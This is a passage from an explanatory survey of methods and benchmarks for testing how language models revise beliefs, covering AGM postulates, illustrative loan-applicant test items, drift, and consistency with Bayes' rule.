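| Success | Nadia has never defaulted on a loan. | A correction: Nadia defaulted in 2019. | Has Nadia ever defaulted? | Yes |
| Vacuity | Applicants with a job and no debts get a loan. Nadia has a job. | Nadia has no debts. | Does Nadia have a job? Will she get a loan? | Yes to both |
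| DP2 | Applicants normally repay, but those with an earlier default normally do not. Nadia is an applicant. | Copy 1: Nadia has defaulted before. Then: Nadia has never defaulted. Copy 2: only the second statement. | Will Nadia repay? | The same from both copies |

The Vacuity item works only if the system does not already believe that Nadia has debts, so the tester has to ask about her debts first. Adding the question "Does Nadia own her home?" would also test Inclusion, because nothing in the item supports an answer and the system should have no opinion. The DP2 item needs no answer key because the tester compares the two copies' answers. If copy 1 rates repayment as less likely than copy 2 does, the supposed default is still affecting its answer after it has learned that no default occurred.

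A system that answered "yes" to everything would pass all three items, so the test also needs items where the correct answer is "no". It should also check for faulty reasoning. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* tested seven models and found that they often affirmed a set of premises in separate questions but denied a conclusion that necessarily followed, with failure rates between 17% and 58%. Such a model might fail the Vacuity item even if it revises correctly. To find out, the tester can supply both facts about Nadia at the start. If the model still does not conclude that she will get a loan, the problem is its reasoning.

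### AGM-Bench

According to its abstract, *AGM-Bench* (ICLR 2026) is the first benchmark based on AGM theory. It tests seven language models on 2,400 artificial reasoning problems of controlled complexity. The problems cover Success, Consistency, Inclusion, Vacuity, Extensionality, Preservation, and the Darwiche–Pearl postulates.

All seven models satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates. They systematically violated Inclusion, which the benchmark treats as a test of minimal change, and Preservation, which it treats as the stability of unrelated beliefs. Over a series of revisions, the models showed severe *belief inertia*, keeping information after it was retracted. They also caused *collateral damage*, giving up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better than ordinary chat models on single revisions but deteriorated faster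 over a series. Both date from early 2025, so their results may not hold for current models.

The failures on Inclusion cover fewer cases than "minimal change" suggests. A contradiction implies every sentence, so the standard version of Inclusion rules nothing out when new information conflicts with old beliefs. A model can violate it only when the two are compatible, by adding a belief they don't support, such as that Nadia owns her home because she has no debts.

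The failures on Preservation may not violate AGM theory. Lin's Preservation condition applies only when new information is compatible with existing beliefs, and when the two conflict, the eight postulates allow a reasoner to lose unrelated beliefs. The benchmark's condition is closer to the additional conditions that Parikh and others proposed. It is probably the more important test for a bank, since correcting an applicant's address should not change what the system believes about the applicant's debts.

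Belief inertia and collateral damage are also opposite faults, so training a model to revise its beliefs more readily might reduce the first but increase the second.

### Revising when nothing requires it

A dataset from 2024, Belief-R, already found that models struggle to tell when to revise. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning*, based it on an experiment by the psychologist Ruth Byrne. In one item, a student who has an essay to finish will study late in the library, and she does have one. The model should conclude that she will study late. It then receives another premise, which takes one of two forms:

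- If the library stays open, she will study late there. People tend to hear this as a further requirement, so the correct answer becomes that she may or may not study late.
- If she has textbooks to read, she will study late in the library. This is merely another reason for going, so the conclusion stands.

The dataset contains 1,074 questions of the first kind and 670 of the second. A GPT-4 model generated the text from a database of everyday causes and effects. Five people labelled each question, and Wilie and colleagues kept those on which at least four agreed. They scored about 30 models by averaging accuracy on the two kinds of question.

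The best models scored about 50%. A model that never revised would do as well, scoring 0% on cases that require revision and 100% on cases that don't. Models that were better at revising often gave up conclusions they should have kept, especially when the original inference involved a negation. Asking models to reason step by step made little difference. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

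The questions that require revision also depend on a debatable standard. The premise about the library staying open is consistent with the first two premises, which in classical logic still imply that the student will study late. Vacuity therefore requires the reasoner to keep that conclusion. The dataset's answer is correct only if the speaker meant "only if the library stays open". Most people assume this, and a useful assistant should too. But a model that takes the premises literally has misread the speaker, which doesn't show that it is unable to revise.

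### Telling revision from drift

A change of mind can look rational even when it was caused by pressure from the other person in the conversation. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) presents a benchmark meant to separate revision, which evidence causes, from *drift*, which conversational pressure causes. The benchmark concerns the user's beliefs rather than the model's. After each of 10 to 50 sessions, the model predicts the user's opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. The user encounters new evidence in only some of the sessions, and in the rest the user's opinions should stay the same.

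The benchmark contains 2,400 series of sessions about health, politics, personal values and products. The table shows results for four of the seven models when they could also read the most relevant earlier sessions.

| Model | Tracking changes based on evidence | Resistance to drift | Sensitivity to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
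| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

Myakala and colleagues conclude that models face a trade-off between following genuine changes in a user's opinion and resisting drift, but the drift scores are weak evidence for this. The published formula compares the direction in which the model's prediction changed with the direction in which the user's opinion changed. If the user's opinion stays the same, as it should in these sessions, the comparison comes to zero and every model gets a perfect score of 1, however much its prediction moved. A model can score below 1 only if the user's recorded opinion did change, and the formula then penalises the model for following that change.

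The last column is easier to interpret. It shows how often a model's prediction moves noticeably in sessions with evidence, minus how often it does so in sessions without evidence. The difference is positive for all four models, although it is very small for Llama 3 8B. The users follow prepared scripts, so no model could influence them. The benchmark therefore cannot support Myakala and colleagues' claim that models already cause users' beliefs to drift.

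*BASIL* (2025) measures a model's drift more directly, using Bayes' rule to calculate how far its beliefs should have moved. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 30%, and the user says they believe it. If the model estimates that users say this twice as often when the claim is true as when it is false, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of 46%. If the model moves to 80% instead, it has moved 34 percentage points further than its own estimates justify.

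Another test is whether a model gives up its weakest beliefs first, as a ranking function would require when the challenges are equally strong. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) told models that their answers were wrong, without giving a reason, and recorded which answers the models defended. On their scale, 1 means higher confidence always goes with a stronger defence, and −1 means the reverse. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 across four sets of questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44.

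Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on a set of factual questions when its confidence was measured from token probabilities, meaning that it gave in most readily when it was most confident. When Pal and colleagues instead estimated confidence by sampling the model's answers repeatedly, it scored 0.64 on the same questions. A tester who used only one method could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

### Comparing updates with Bayes' rule

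Tests of conditional probability check a model's new probabilities against its own earlier ones, so they need no agreed answers. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, give an example in which a speaker's favourite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. The evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The test uses separate copies of a model to obtain three pairs of probabilities:

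- The *priors* are the probabilities of the two names before the evidence.
- The *likelihoods* are the probabilities of the evidence after each name.
- The *posteriors* are the probabilities of the two names after the evidence.

With A for Austen, S for Shakespeare and x for the evidence, Bayes' rule requires:

log [P(A|x) / P(S|x)] − log [P(A) / P(S)] = log [P(x|A) / P(x|S)]

The left side is the observed update and the right side is the expected one. Suppose a model at first considers Shakespeare twice as probable as Austen, and the evidence six times as probable from an Austen reader. It should then consider Austen three times as probable as Shakespeare. If it instead considers them equally probable, the ratio has changed by a factor of two rather than six, which is 39% of the required update on the logarithmic scale. The same equation holds for ranks if differences in rank replace the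 logarithms of the ratios, so a tester could also apply it to a system that stores ranks.

Imran and colleagues calculated both sides for 6,460 cases. Their *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between the observed and expected updates. They also report the slope of this relation, which would be 1 for a perfect reasoner. The table gives the smaller and the larger model they list from each family.

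| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.6 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 | 64% and 68% |
| Pythia | 0.2 and 12 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 | 64% and 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 and 10.3 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 | 70% and 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 and 8.0 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 | 74% and 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 and 14.8 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 | 74% and 76% |

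Larger models were more consistent with Bayes' rule, but every model updated too little. The coefficient doesn't show this, because a model that always made exactly a third of the required update would have a perfect coefficient of 1. Imran and colleagues suggest that the small updates have to do with the evidence sentences being much less probable than the names. They tested only base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so the results may not extend to chat assistants.

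Pal and colleagues tested seven models that had received such training. They asked each model whether a patient had diabetes, first giving it some of the patient's measurements and then the rest. They also asked for the likelihoods and used them to calculate what the second probability should have been. The root-mean-square difference between the stated and calculated probabilities was about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and between 33 and 50 for the other six.

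For every model except GPT-4o, the probability stated after the new measurements predicted the diagnosis less well than the one stated before them. For the same models, the calculated probabilities predicted the diagnosis better than the stated ones. This suggests that the likelihoods contained useful information and that these models failed to combine it with their earlier probabilities.

Updates can also be too large. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* compared Llama-3.1-70B with a Bayesian reasoner in two-player poker. The model's updates were three to six times as large as they should have been. They also had almost no relation to the strength of the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06), so no single correction factor could repair them. The model gave the opponent's worst category of hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%.

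*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to games and reports that updates become less consistent with Bayes' rule as an interaction goes on. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) also tracks a model's beliefs as evidence accumulates over a conversation, instead of scoring only its final answer.

### Inferring the method from past revisions

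Testing postulates one at a time shows which ones a system violates, but not what it will believe next. Hunter and Boyarinov (2022), in *BRL*, present a toolkit that learns which revision operator an agent uses from a record of its past revisions. They argue that an intelligent agent needs to be able to learn this about others in order to predict how they will change their minds.

The loan system shows how much an observer can learn from such a record. The system initially believes that there was no default and that the applicant will repay. An observer who knows only this cannot tell how the system orders the other three worlds, and there are 13 possible orders if ties are allowed. Suppose one copy of the system learns of a default and concludes that the applicant will not repay. The world with a default and no repayment must then be more plausible than the one with a default and repayment,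 which leaves five possible orders. If another copy learns that the applicant will not repay and still believes that there was no default, only one of those five orders remains.

A further test can distinguish between revision methods. Suppose the system next learns of a default and then of repayment. Whether it still believes the default occurred shows whether it uses lexicographic or natural revision. To tell natural from restrained revision, the observer would need a case with tied worlds.

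This approach needs far more observations as the number of propositions grows. A system with ten propositions has 1,024 worlds. If it starts with one world open and ranks the other 1,023 without ties, an observer needs at least 1,022 revisions from that same starting state to establish the whole order, because each revision can settle the order of only one pair of neighbouring worlds. A learning program can use fewer revisions by guessing the rest of the order from patterns, but its predictions may then be wrong. It also has to assume that the agent uses one stable method. If rewording a report changes how a language model revises, no AGM operator fits the model's record exactly.

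### Reading a failure

Sensitivity to wording can look like a failure to revise properly. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked 350 questions in several logically equivalent forms, such as with a double negation. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the basic questions correctly but scored 60.3% for consistency. If a tester words the question differently before and after the new information, some of the apparent revisions will be due to the wording instead. Using the same wording both times helps. A control run with irrelevant new information also helps, because any change in that run shows how unstable the answers are anyway.

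Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues argue in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation* that tests with known correct answers don't separate a model's consistency from its ability to solve the task. The paper therefore focuses on whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its context grows.

A model may also accept a statement only for the sake of argument, which Bonanno distinguishes as supposing rather than learning. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla tried to manipulate models into accepting false claims in five subject areas. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted, and explicitly distinguished adopting a premise from revising a belief. Such a model might pass the Success item about Nadia by treating it as an exercise. A tester could check whether the model had supposed the statement or learned it by later giving it a practical task,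 such as deciding whether to offer Nadia a loan.

A model's stated beliefs may differ from those that guide its actions. Pal and colleagues asked models for the probability of future events and then had them bet on the same events at market prices. Each model bet on the side favoured by its stated probability at most 79% of the time, and it was common for GPT models to bet on the other side in most cases. The market price gave the models new information, but this cannot explain the results, because a bettor who moves part of the way towards the price should bet less, not switch sides. Most of the models could bet correctly on a coin toss, so they generally understood the task.

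Testers can observe a system's choices instead of relying on its stated beliefs. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, had DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 choose repeatedly between two options whose chances of paying off changed without warning. The models nearly always repeated a choice that had just paid off, and they adapted rigidly when the odds changed. Testers can also examine a model's internal beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* reports that updates in these beliefs were substantially closer to Bayes' rule than updates in the models' stated beliefs, at least early in a game. In those cases, the model had information that its answers did not express.

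*Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes behaving intelligently from being rational in a stricter sense that depends on a system's internal states. On the stricter view, a failed test is evidence of irrationality only if the model has beliefs, though the failure would still give a bank a reason not to use the model.

### When the standards disagree

A model can fail a test of Vacuity because it correctly follows Bayes' rule. Suppose a model counts a claim as a belief when its probability is at least 75%. It estimates that half of all applicants rent their homes and the rest own them, and that 64% of renters and 96% of owners repay. It therefore gives a new applicant an 80% chance of repaying, which counts as a belief, and holds no belief about whether the applicant rents. When it learns that the applicant rents, Bayes' rule lowers the chance of repaying to 64%, so the model loses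 the belief that the applicant will repay. Vacuity required it to keep that belief, because the news was compatible with everything the model believed.

*On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) proves a similar result for a revision rule based on such thresholds. The rule satisfies Success and Inclusion but can violate Closure, Vacuity and Consistency. Testers should therefore decide in advance whether a system is meant to hold outright beliefs or probabilities. AGM-Bench is a fair test of outright beliefs, and Imran and colleagues' coefficient is a fair test of probabilities.

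The most serious disagreement concerns Success. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, defends the AGM postulates as a description of rational revision and treats real-life counterexamples as cases of irrationality. On this view, a model that rejects new information has made a mistake. But if someone anonymously claims that Nadia once defaulted, an assistant that accepts the claim satisfies Success, and she may be refused a loan as a result. The high Success rates in AGM-Bench may therefore partly reflect gullibility.

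DP2 faces a similar objection. When two reports about Nadia contradict each other, a sensible assistant may trust the second less than it would have without the first, because at least one must be wrong. DP2 rules this out because it requires the earlier report to make no difference.

One remedy is to say in each test item that the information is reliable, so that accepting it is clearly correct. Another is to report the same default from different sources, such as a court record, a colleague's recollection and an anonymous message, giving each report to a fresh copy of the system. The system should accept the court record, and it should never accept the anonymous message while rejecting the colleague's recollection. How sceptical it should otherwise be depends on who uses it, as in Rago and Martinez's three settings.

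Bayes' rule accounts for a source's reliability through the likelihoods. If an anonymous message is equally probable whether or not Nadia defaulted, it should not change the system's belief. But the likelihoods in these tests come from the model itself, so a model that assumed every message was truthful could believe every lie and still be consistent with Bayes' rule. To detect this, testers need sources with known error rates, so that they can compare the model's trust in each source with how often that source is right.
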